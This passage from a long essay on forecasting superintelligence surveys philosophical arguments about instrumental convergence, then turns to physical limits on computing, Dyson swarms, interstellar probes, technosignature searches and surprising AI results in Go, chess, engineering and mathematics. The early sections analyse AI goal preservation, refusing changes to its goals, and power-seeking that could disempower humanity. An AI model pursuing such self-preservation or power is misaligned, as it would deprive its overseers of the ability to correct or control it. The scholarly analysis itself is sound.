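Bostrom says that certain things would help an agent with almost any goal, and infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Gallow's main criticism is of that inference. He replies that being a billionaire would help him with his goals too, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. A machine sent out for a quart of milk that wants only to bring it back as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind on the way to the shop.

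To see what survives this objection, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia always chooses whatever has the best expected result by her own standards. Under his assumptions, given any two courses of action, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, which seems to count strongly against instrumental convergence. But he finds that with more than two options, or a series of choices, some kinds of choice become more likely than others.

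One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible outcomes gets roughly the average of their scores, which is rarely the highest score. Gallow thinks this might even make Sia less likely to improve her own mind, since she couldn't be sure what she would do afterwards.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will choose between A and B, and can first change her desires so that she will certainly choose A. If she keeps her desires, she will get whichever she now likes better. There are three possible outcomes: she keeps her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets B, or changes them and gets A. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, keeping her desires is the better choice two times out of three.

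Finally, Sia tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. Gallow imagines a game in which she sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite. She should take the first only if it is her favourite, so there is a nine in ten chance that she will wait for one of the other nine.

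This last result can help defend instrumental convergence. Suppose a machine has ten possible plans, and nine of them start with building a power station. Even if each plan were equally likely to be the best, the machine would probably start by building a power station. But nobody has counted real plans to see whether most of them share a first step, and Gallow would add that plans with more steps may leave more to chance, which makes them less likely to be the best.

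Gallow doesn't think a bias towards having more choices amounts to a bias towards survival. He imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of the available plans involve playing at least one round, so if Sia picks one plan and sticks to it, she will probably pull the trigger. The example shows that the two biases are different, but it works only because Sia has no choices left after she takes the safe option. Outside games like this one, an agent usually has more choices if it avoids a one-in-six chance of dying than if it takes it.

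Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the bias towards keeping one's goals. They argue that an agent can be good at choosing means to its goals without preserving those goals. It would be irrational for an agent to have a goal and refuse to take the necessary means to it. But an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants.

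The obvious reply is that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to drop it. A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, on the forum LessWrong, thought the dispute was mostly about the word "goal". People worry about a machine that cares about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him happy to kill because he didn't want people to die, whether or not taking it counted as irrational. The paper may be right about what rationality requires, but a forecaster only needs to know whether the machine would accept a change to its goals.

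### What can be proved about power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for what was right in the original idea, partly in answer to Gallow. He starts from an agent that can choose among lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 60% chance of rain and a 40% chance of sun. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

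Tarsney then supposes that we know nothing about the agent's goals except that it isn't indifferent to everything, so no outcome is more likely than any other to be its favourite. He proves that if one situation offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation's range of lotteries is wider in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that situation.

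Suppose the agent's best option gives it a 60% chance of something it likes and a 40% chance of something it likes less. If its range of options widens in every direction, it can shift a little of the probability towards the outcome it prefers, say to 65% and 35%. It will want to do this whatever the two outcomes are. Money, energy and computing power come close to widening an agent's options in this way, because they are useful for so many purposes. Tarsney admits that this takes some idealisation, since real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others.

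He also proves that no ranking by power can cover every choice and still predict what an agent with unknown goals would do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and a machine has to choose between two devices. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. If the machine hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest, the first device guarantees that it will be happy, while the second gives it an 11/12 chance. If it loves one outcome and doesn't care about the rest, the first device gives it a 1/9 chance of getting that outcome and the second a 1/4 chance. To predict which device it will choose, we have to know whether most outcomes would make it happy or only a few.

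The results are most useful when an agent could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting unless they were already doing very well or would have to give up a great deal to attempt it. In a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for nearly absolute power, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence.

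Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the case for convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If, for example, promoting a goal means making success more likely, then a machine already certain of success would gain nothing from a second power station, however useful power stations are in general.

### How far would it go?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate. One is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The strongest is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.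 An agent with several goals may be unwilling to sacrifice some of them for power.

He is also unimpressed by examples of training gone wrong. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It answered no and gave sensible reasons. As with the science-fiction test, this shows that the model could identify the right answer, but it is much weaker evidence of how a far more capable agent would act over several years with nobody checking.

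Thorstad is mainly arguing about whether AI threatens human survival, and other philosophers are also divided on this. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne maintain in a reply to their critics that convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek power and self-preservation, while Svarc argues that they have not shown that very powerful systems would come into destructive conflict with people. But predicting what a superintelligence would build requires much weaker assumptions than predicting a catastrophe. A machine that was unwilling to steal could still want more electricity, and it might apply for planning permission and build a power station.

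### If there is no final goal

All of these arguments assume that a superintelligence would have reasonably stable goals. A language model can help one person argue for a new road and another argue against it, and it isn't obvious that the model has a goal of its own in either conversation. Gallow wonders whether future AI systems will have desires at all, since most technology is useful without having any.

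*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses the engineer Eric Drexler's model, in which advanced AI consists of many separate services. One might design drugs and another might check the designs, with no central system that has goals of its own. If superintelligence took this form, predicting what it would make would mostly mean predicting what its users would ask for. The post adds that there may still be pressure to build systems that act more like agents. A customer may well prefer a single system that can work independently to forty services that each need instructions.

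At the other extreme, *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds that a superintelligence is very likely to behave as though it has goals, and very likely to have the wrong ones. One common argument for expecting goals is that training should remove inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap what it has for something it prefers. Someone could keep offering it swaps until it had no money left. Training that penalised such losses would favour agents with consistent preferences.

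Tarsney is sceptical of this argument, though he uses the standard assumption of consistent preferences in his own proofs. An agent could avoid being cheated by remembering that it had already paid to give up the tea, or it might never meet anyone who tried the trick. Even if training did produce consistent preferences, they might be preferences about how to behave, such as always doing what the user asks. Such a system could be perfectly consistent without wanting the world to end up in any particular state. The behaviour of today's models when they are free to choose offers some evidence on this.

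### Hanson's argument from competition

Hanson's forecasts start from competition, so they don't depend on knowing what any particular machine wants. If there are many machines and some grow faster than others, the fast growers will eventually own most of what exists. In his 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, he applied this reasoning to space. He argued that the colonists at the front of a wave spreading through the galaxy would be the ones that put the most effort into spreading, because any that stopped to settle would fall behind.

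Suppose there are a hundred machines of equal size. Ninety-nine of them spend part of their income on whatever they value and grow by 5% a year. The last reinvests everything and grows by 10%. After 99 years, it is bigger than all the others combined. An observer who knew nothing about the machines' final goals, or thought they had none, could still have predicted that most of the resources would end up with a machine that reinvested, but not what that machine would do if it ever stopped reinvesting.

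The argument requires continuing competition. In his comment on Vinge, Bostrom agreed that economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, but suspected there might not be several of them. A single dominant machine could spend its income on things that don't help it grow, such as park benches, without the risk of being overtaken. A group of machines could also agree to limit their growth if they could detect cheating.

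Selection also needs time and lasting differences. People in rich countries could afford to raise far more children than they do, and over enough generations selection might favour those who want large families. So far, birth rates have mostly fallen as countries have become richer, because customs and contraception have changed much faster than selection can work. Machines might copy themselves in minutes, so selection among them could be much quicker. But if they all copied themselves exactly and kept the same goals, selection would have no differences to act on.

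## Physics and astronomy: what could be built, and whether anyone has built it

A superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics regardless of its goals, so people can work out some of what it could build without knowing them.

In 1998, in one of the comments on Vinge's ideas that Hanson collected, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that studying the laws of physics can rule out some futures, even when it can't show which one will happen. People often claimed that after the singularity anything those laws allow would become possible, and some took this as a reason to stop forecasting. Nielsen thought the claim left forecasters a great deal to do, because nobody understands very well what the laws allow.

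Nielsen gave examples of physical limits. If Einstein's theory of relativity is right, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so it is very likely that no machine will ever signal faster than light. In 1982, two groups of physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proofs used only elementary facts known since the 1920s, so this limit had gone unnoticed for half a century, and there may be others like it. Vinge had once suggested that superhuman minds could reach any goal that a human could state and measure, but he accepted that Nielsen had found some clear exceptions. Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about how social and political institutions would develop.

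### A ceiling and a floor

Exploratory engineering, a term from Eric Drexler, means working out what known physical law permits someone to build, without claiming that anyone will build it. Freeman Dyson had already worked this way in the 1960s. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) quotes Dyson calling his proposals an "existence proof". Dyson described "crude and clumsy methods" for doing enormous things, such as taking planets apart, and pointed out that his conclusions would still hold if someone found more elegant methods.

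Physical limits set an upper bound on what a superintelligence could do, and exploratory engineering sets a lower bound. If a clumsy human design would work, a superintelligence could do at least as well, though it need not use that design. For example, an engineer in 1800 could have planned a line of several hundred ships with signal flags to show that a message could cross the Atlantic in a few hours. Although nobody ever needed the ships, he would have been right that fast messages were possible.

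### What it costs to erase a bit

The best-known ceiling on computing comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who in 1961 found the least energy that it takes to erase information. A memory cell that holds one bit is in one of two states. To erase it, a machine puts it into a fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before. The cell no longer records which state it was in, but the laws of physics don't allow that difference to disappear altogether. It passes into the surroundings as heat, and the least possible amount is

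*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or joules per second. A machine that caught all of it and ran at 300 K could therefore erase at most

(3.8 × 10^26) / (2.9 × 10^−21) ≈ 1.3 × 10^47

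bits a second. Wright's fuller calculation raises this by about a quarter, mainly because heat that leaves as radiation carries off more disorder per joule than the simple formula assumes. For comparison, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, estimates that a human brain handles about 10^16 bits a second. On that estimate, all the human brains alive handle roughly 10^26, so the machine would have about 10^21 times their capacity.

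Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which not every step of a computation has to do. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it could give off far less heat. But Wright notes that such a machine would still make errors and would have to erase bits to correct them.

In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a different limit, on how fast a kilogram of matter could compute. He used Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's theorem that a system with average energy *E* can pass from one distinguishable state to another at most 4*E*/*h* times a second, where *h* is Planck's constant. A kilogram has about 9 × 10^16 joules of energy by Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², so it could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. To reach this limit, a computer would have to use the energy of its entire mass for computing, and the one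 Lloyd described would be hotter than the centre of the Sun.

The two limits can be used to check particular forecasts. De Garis predicts "artilects", godlike machines that store one bit on each atom and switch it in a quadrillionth of a second. He estimates that a hand-sized artilect would switch about 10^40 bits a second, which is about fifty billion times slower than Lloyd's limit for a kilogram. But if it erased a bit with every switch at room temperature, it would give off nearly 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis saw that such circuits would explode, so his artilects have to use reversible computing. They could then grow to the size of asteroids.

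He calls these machines godlike because of their speed, provided someone finds out how to make them intelligent. Physics can limit how many bits a machine handles but not what it does with them, so a machine could use 10^47 erasures a second to prove theorems or to count.

### Hot and small, or cold and large

Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. With the same energy, a machine at 10 K could erase thirty times as many bits as one at 300 K. Using the whole output of the Sun, it could erase about 4 × 10^48 bits a second. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) points out that a cold machine around a star can also extract more useful energy from the starlight.

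Garrett (2026) argues in *Slysh haloes* that old civilisations would therefore move their computing far from their stars. At 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, an object in sunlight settles at about 12 K without a refrigerator. The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps space at about 2.7 K. This sets a lower limit, because a machine cannot get rid of heat by radiating it into surroundings as warm as itself.

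Running cold also has drawbacks. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a machine at 10 K would need about 800,000 times the radiator area it needs at 300 K to shed the same heat. If the machine were as wide as the orbit where sunlight keeps objects at 12 K, a signal at the speed of light would take more than six days to cross it, so it might behave more like many separate minds in slow communication than like a single mind.

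Wright uses the same physics as Garrett but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Doubling the computing done by a complete sphere of machinery around a star would take sixteen times the mass, so a builder short of material would do best with a small, hot structure close to the star. Garrett accepts this calculation but thinks a long-lived civilisation would be limited more by energy than by material, and would want the most computing from every joule.

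Even if we knew that a superintelligence wanted to compute as much as possible, we could not say whether it would build near the Sun or far beyond Pluto unless we also knew which resources it was short of and whether it was in a hurry.

### Collecting a star's light

The best-known design is the Dyson sphere, which Dyson proposed in 1960. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), Dyson soon explained that he meant a swarm of separate collectors orbiting the star. A solid shell, which the name suggests, would be unstable. Each collector would catch sunlight on one side, use the energy, and give it off as heat.

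Known physics permits a Dyson swarm. It would consist of solar panels and radiators, which people already make, but in vast numbers. Wright calculates that a layer one centimetre thick surrounding the Sun at the Earth's distance would take about as much matter as the Earth contains. Humans have so far put about a tenth of a square kilometre of solar panels into orbit. Nobody would have to plan the whole swarm in advance. Wright compares it to a forest, where each tree grows a little more until together they block most of the light from the ground.

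Robert Bradbury proposed a more elaborate design in the 1990s. His "Matrioshka brain", named after Russian nesting dolls, is a set of computing swarms one inside another. The innermost runs on starlight, and each of the others runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. The mailing-list post *M-Brains trump J-Brains* estimates that a single layer might use about 30% of a star's power, while several could use 80% to 90%. Another post, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, adds that builders could make each layer from materials suited to its temperature, and that the outermost layer would be almost as cold as space.

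Physics permits this too, but Wright found that it may be pointless. For an ideal computer, the amount of computing that a layer can do is proportional to

1/*T*(out) − 1/*T*(in),

where *T*(in) is the temperature of the radiation it receives and *T*(out) is the temperature at which it gives off heat. Suppose the star's surface is at 6,000 K, the inner layer at 1,000 K and the outer layer at 100 K. If we multiply everything by 6,000 to avoid fractions, the inner layer does 6 − 1 = 5 units of computing and the outer one does 60 − 6 = 54, which makes 59. Without the inner layer, the outer one would do 60 − 1 = 59 by itself.

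If the engines that power the computers are less than ideal, inner layers reduce the total. Nested layers help only when the computers use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, as ours do, so that running them colder saves nothing. Bradbury's design might therefore suit a civilisation with fairly poor computers and plenty of building material. It is an odd choice for a superintelligence near the limits of physics, although people often cite it as something one would build. A human found this flaw with a page of algebra, and a superintelligence would presumably find others in designs that still look good to us.

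### Probes to other galaxies

In his comment on Vinge, Bostrom was reasonably confident that a superintelligence would start to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that this would take only modest resources from a civilisation that could already use the power of a star. A Dyson swarm would have to power the launches for only six hours, hence the title.

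In this plan, the builders send probes from one solar system directly to every galaxy they can reach. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, so the number of galaxies within reach depends on how fast the probes travel. It is about 116 million at half the speed of light, and more than four billion at 99%. Each probe lands on a suitable piece of rock, makes copies of itself, and sends them to the other stars in that galaxy.

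Launching the probes would take surprisingly little energy. A one-tonne probe at half the speed of light has about 1.4 × 10^19 joules of kinetic energy. If the launcher wasted nothing, 116 million such probes would take 1.6 × 10^27 joules, which the Sun gives off in about four seconds. Real launchers would waste a good deal of energy, and the probes would have to carry fuel to slow down, but in six hours the Sun gives off about 5,000 times that minimum.

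People know how to build solar panels, but they are far from knowing how to build the probes. At half the speed of light, a milligram of dust would hit a probe with the energy of about three tonnes of TNT. The probe would have to survive such impacts for millions of years and then build a factory from whatever it found. No known physical law forbids this, and bacteria show that very small things can copy themselves from simple materials.

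### Waiting for the cold

If computing takes less energy at lower temperatures, a civilisation might save its energy and do more computing later, because the universe is still expanding and cooling. In 2016, Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that advanced civilisations might already be dormant for this reason. They called this aestivation, after the dormancy of some animals in hot summers, and estimated that a civilisation might eventually do up to 10^30 times as much computing by waiting.

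Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel disputed this in 2019. Erasing a bit means moving disorder somewhere else, and heating empty space is only one way to do it. The present universe contains vast reservoirs that are much less disordered than they could be. As Garrett summarises the reply, a civilisation could export its disorder to those now, so computing today need not use more resources than computing later. Garrett adds that even a sleeping civilisation would need some working machinery to maintain itself.

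That makes aestivation doubtful. A superintelligence might have other reasons to wait, but on this view waiting would not bring the enormous increase in computation that made it attractive.

### Making a universe

De Garis (2011), in *From cosmism to deism*, suggests that artilects (superintelligent machines) might spend their time designing and building whole universes. He admits that a human trying to imagine their thoughts is like a mouse trying to imagine ours, but he speculates anyway in case some of his guesses are right. He thinks this one is plausible because the physicist Alan Guth has already worked out a mathematical model of how to make a baby universe. De Garis argues that if a human can conceive of making a universe, perhaps an artilect could do it.

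Physicists don't know whether anyone could create a new universe. Alan Guth and others studied what would happen if someone created a tiny region of space in an extremely dense, unstable state called a false vacuum. Under some conditions, the region would look like a small black hole from outside, while inside it would expand into a separate universe. In 1987, Guth and Edward Farhi found that, without quantum effects, the expansion would have to begin from a singularity, which nobody knows how to make. They later studied with Jemal Guven whether a quantum process could avoid the need for a singularity. Physicists would need a well-tested quantum theory of gravity to be sure, and they don't have one.

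Universe-making is therefore speculative. We don't yet know whether the obstacle is a lack of skill, which a cleverer engineer could overcome, or a physical law that forbids the process.

Even if making a new universe is possible, its maker, unlike the builders of the other projects, would presumably get no energy, material or information from it, because the new universe would pinch off from ours. Machines with very different goals might all want a Dyson swarm for its energy, but a superintelligence would have to want a universe for its own sake, or want whatever might happen in one. De Garis also asks how humans could ever learn that such universes existed, and has no answer.

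### Looking for the heat

If other civilisations exist, some of them may have built superintelligences long ago, and astronomers might be able to see the results. Dyson proposed his sphere as something to look for. Whatever the builders did with a star's light, they could not store that much energy for long, so nearly all of it would have to leave as heat, which would appear as an excess of infrared light. Astronomers can search for this excess even if nobody wants to send us a message.

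Early searches used IRAS, an infrared satellite launched in 1983. Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008) describes a search by the physicist Richard Carrigan. It could have detected complete Dyson spheres around Sun-like stars out to about 300 parsecs, or nearly 1,000 light years, a region that contains about a million such stars. Carrigan ended up with seventeen candidates, none of them strong.

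*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) also searched for partial spheres. It began with about five million stars within 300 parsecs and combined measurements from the Gaia space telescope, the 2MASS survey and the infrared telescope WISE. Only about 320,000 of the stars had usable detections at the two longest infrared wavelengths, where a sphere should show up best.

The team then calculated what 265 ordinary stars would look like with spheres around them that blocked at least a tenth of their light and had temperatures from 100 to 700 K. This gave 220,745 models. About 11,000 of the observed stars closely matched one of them. Many of these were young stars in clouds of warm dust, and the team used a neural network to help find and remove them. After further checks, including inspecting the images by eye, seven candidates remained. All were M dwarfs, which are small,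 cool stars, and the team could not easily explain their infrared light by natural causes.

WISE takes very blurred pictures at these wavelengths, so light from a distant galaxy can seem to come from a star in front of it. Within weeks, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources near three of the seven candidates, A, B and G. Sharper radio observations showed that the source near G was a galaxy with an active black hole, well away from the star.

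In July 2026, Ren, Garrett and colleagues used old images from many telescopes to study the other six candidates and three newer ones, and reported the results in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*. They found strong evidence of background objects for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and no obvious sign of one for D, E or F.

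The James Webb Space Telescope had by then observed D and E. In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found a distant galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star, and these galaxies were producing the extra infrared light. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, the star supplied only about 2% of the light at D and 10% at E. A Dyson sphere at the right temperature would have been far too close to its star for the telescope to separate the two.

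Three of the original seven candidates have turned out to be background galaxies, two more very probably are, and A may well be. Nobody has found a galaxy behind F, but that is weak evidence that none is there, since the same archives had shown nothing clear behind D and E.

Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the 2024 team had expected so few chance alignments of this kind. That team estimated the chance of a suitable galaxy lying close behind any one star at about 1.2 in 100,000. They applied it to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But some of those stars were probably in the sample only because a galaxy behind them had made them look bright enough to detect. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. That is too high, because other steps in the search would have rejected many of these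 cases, but a search through millions of stars for the strangest few will tend to find coincidences.

### What follows from an empty sky

Astronomers have also searched whole galaxies for waste heat from technology. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses a simple rule to set an upper limit when a search finds nothing. If a given level of waste heat would have been detectable in each of *N* galaxies and none showed it, then with 95% confidence the fraction of galaxies with that much waste heat is below about 3/*N*. For 3,000 galaxies with no detection, the limit is about one in a thousand.

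These limits apply only to structures the telescopes could have detected. Ordinary galaxies contain warm dust, which also glows, so one earlier survey could rule out only structures that absorbed more than about 50% to 80% of a galaxy's starlight, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026). Garrett points out that nearly all searches have looked for machinery at 100 to 600 K and would have missed the cold machines he expects. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) describes a way to draw energy from a star's rotation that would give off about a hundred million times less heat than a full Dyson sphere, far too little for WISE to detect at typical distances. Astronomers can therefore say that complete, warm Dyson spheres are rare if they exist at all, but they can say much less about smaller or colder structures.

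It is still surprising that nobody has arrived. A probe travelling at half the speed of light could cross our galaxy in about 200,000 years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, builders in millions of other galaxies could have reached us too. SciTechDaily quotes a comment on their paper that a choice not to expand would explain this only if every advanced civilisation in billions of galaxies had made that choice over billions of years.

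The empty sky could mean that superintelligences don't build on a large scale, or that there are none out there. Suppose that *N* of them have had time to build something we would have noticed, and each does so independently with probability *p*. The chance that we see nothing is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *N* is a thousand, *p* is probably below 0.3%, and we should expect a superintelligence on Earth not to build on that scale either, if it is at all like the others. If *N* is one, *p* could easily be a half. If *N* is zero, the sky is no evidence about *p*. Nobody knows *N*, because nobody knows how often life begins or how often it leads to superintelligence.

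If such builders spread at close to the speed of light and leave no room for anyone else, astronomers can exist only in places the builders have not yet reached. They would see the builders coming only shortly before they arrived. Most astronomers would therefore see no sign of such builders, even if they were fairly common.

So the searches count against the view that the universe is full of superintelligences that usually surround stars with warm machinery. The evidence so far does little to rule out the possibility that superintelligences usually build such machinery but are very rare.

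### Human ideas, enlarged

Humans proposed all of these designs, and most resemble the technology of their time. Dyson proposed his collectors two years after the first solar-powered satellite. Bradbury proposed putting computers around the Sun in the decade when computers became common in homes. Garrett cites current plans for data centres in orbit as a sign that the move he predicts may have begun. He may be right, but a forecaster in 2026 would find data centres easy to imagine whether or not a superintelligence would want them.

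Vinge suggested in his 1998 replies that superhuman minds might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, or that people might take one for a force of nature and never recognise it as a mind. Wright concedes that anyone able to rearrange a planet's worth of matter would presumably use methods we could not imagine. His equations may also leave out constraints that nobody has thought of.

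Physics may be incomplete. In 1862, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Sun could have been shining. The best energy source he knew of was the heat that matter releases as it falls together under gravity. He concluded that the Sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years and could not go on for many million more, unless there were sources nobody had discovered. The Sun is powered by nuclear fusion, which was undiscovered at the time. It is about 4.6 billion years old and has fuel for several billion years more.

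Kelvin was right that the Sun needed a store of energy to shine, and right about how much energy gravity could supply, but he assumed that the sources he knew of were the only ones. Forecasts about superintelligence can fail in the same way. Landauer's limit would probably survive the discovery of a new fuel, because it rests on very general laws about heat and disorder, and a machine that erased bits would still have to get rid of the heat. The forecast that the machine would surround the Sun with collectors is much less secure, because it depends on sunlight being the best large supply of energy within reach. Like the eleventh-century reader of the air conditioner's blueprint, we may not know the regularity in nature that the real design would use.

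## Present AI systems on set tasks: results that experts did not foresee

AI systems have already produced game moves, machines and proofs that surprised experts. None of these systems is a superintelligence, but unlike thought experiments, they produce actual results, so researchers can check whether anyone foresaw those results and whether people could understand them afterward.

### A stone on the fifth line

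In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Go teachers had long advised against playing this move so far from the edge, because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. Some professional players commenting on the match thought at first that it was a mistake. The part of AlphaGo trained to predict human moves put the chance that a human would play there at about one in 10,000.

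Strong players could soon explain the move. The stone gave up territory at the side for influence in the centre, which turned out to be worth more. Professionals then began to play such moves themselves. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After programs like AlphaGo appeared, professionals chose better moves and more often played moves that nobody had tried before.

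In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given odds of about one in 10,000. The program responded badly and lost.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it might have found ideas that no human had thought of. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to people.

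AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers inside its neural network, and the researchers treated a concept as a pattern in those numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a pattern that was consistently stronger in the chosen line. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. The pattern also had to be teachable, meaning a weaker version of the program could learn it from example positions and then find the right moves.

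Four top grandmasters took part in the last stage. Each tried to solve positions that illustrated a few of the concepts, studied how AlphaZero would have played them, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved. Nobody gave them definitions, so a person can learn a concept from a machine's examples before anyone has put it into words.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have chess knowledge that humans lack, but that people can learn it. The study tested only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to the type of puzzle. More importantly, the grandmasters saw only concepts that the weaker program could learn, so the study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's extra knowledge, but not that they can learn all of it.

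### Detectors and chips

A gravitational-wave detector splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two long arms, and brings them back together. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by much less than the width of a proton, which alters how the halves recombine. Physicists have spent decades improving this layout by hand.

Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari had a program search for other layouts, and described the results in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023). The program started with a grid full of mirrors, lasers and other parts. It adjusted their settings to make a simulated detector more sensitive, then removed the parts that contributed nothing. The best designs could survey up to fifty times the volume of space covered by the best human designs. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, such a detector would pick up the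 same event about 3.7 times as far away.

Adhikari later told an interviewer that the first designs were too complicated to follow, and that he would have called them ridiculous if a student had brought them to him. After months of work, the team found that one design used an extra ring, about three kilometres long, where light circulated before reaching the sensor. The ring reduced quantum noise using a principle that Russian theorists had described decades earlier, though nobody had built a detector that used it. The team has published 50 designs so that other physicists can figure out how the rest work. All the evidence that the designs would work comes from simulations.

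Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton did something similar with wireless chips, working with Uday Khankhoje at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. These chips contain patterns of metal that guide high-frequency signals, which engineers usually design by adapting a few familiar shapes. The researchers divided the area into tiny squares, each either metal or bare. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2^400 patterns, or about 10^120, far too many to simulate. They trained a neural network to estimate quickly how any pattern would behave, and used it to search for good ones. The resulting layouts look like random blotches. The group checked its method against detailed simulations and measurements of real circuits. When Princeton announced the work in January 2025, Sengupta said that humans cannot really understand the structures, but that these structures can work better. He also warned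 that the method produces some designs that fail, which human engineers have to catch.

The blotches are consistent with known physics, and an engineer can calculate how a signal will pass through any one of them, but she may not be able to say why one pattern works and a slightly different one does not. Physicists found a short explanation for the ring in the detector and could use it elsewhere. The chip is a small version of the machine in which every part affects every other. Its performance depends on hundreds of squares acting together, so there may be no such explanation for it.

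Both programs could do a much narrower range of work than an engineer can. People gave each one a measure of success and a way to calculate it, and the program searched for solutions that scored well.

### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The systems that produced the new mathematics of 2026 are far more general, and specialists had often said beforehand what answers they expected.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. A famous problem is whether a smooth flow in unlimited three-dimensional space always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that some vanishingly small part of the fluid reaches infinite speed. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that a smooth flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents sent one another almost five million messages, according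 to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

Specialists had changed their minds about a Navier–Stokes blowup before AI systems were involved. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed in one. Opinion began to shift after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a blowup for fluid spinning inside a cylinder in the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction.

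Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa then found a new approach. They combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that the combination blew up. The force on each layer was smooth, but the total force was not, so their result did not meet the terms of the prize problem. OpenAI's agents used the same approach and found a way to keep the total force smooth. So did the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on related equations with several AI models.

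By 2026, a specialist could have named the likely answer, a promising method and the remaining obstacle, but nobody could have described how to overcome it.

### Fewer than n log n steps

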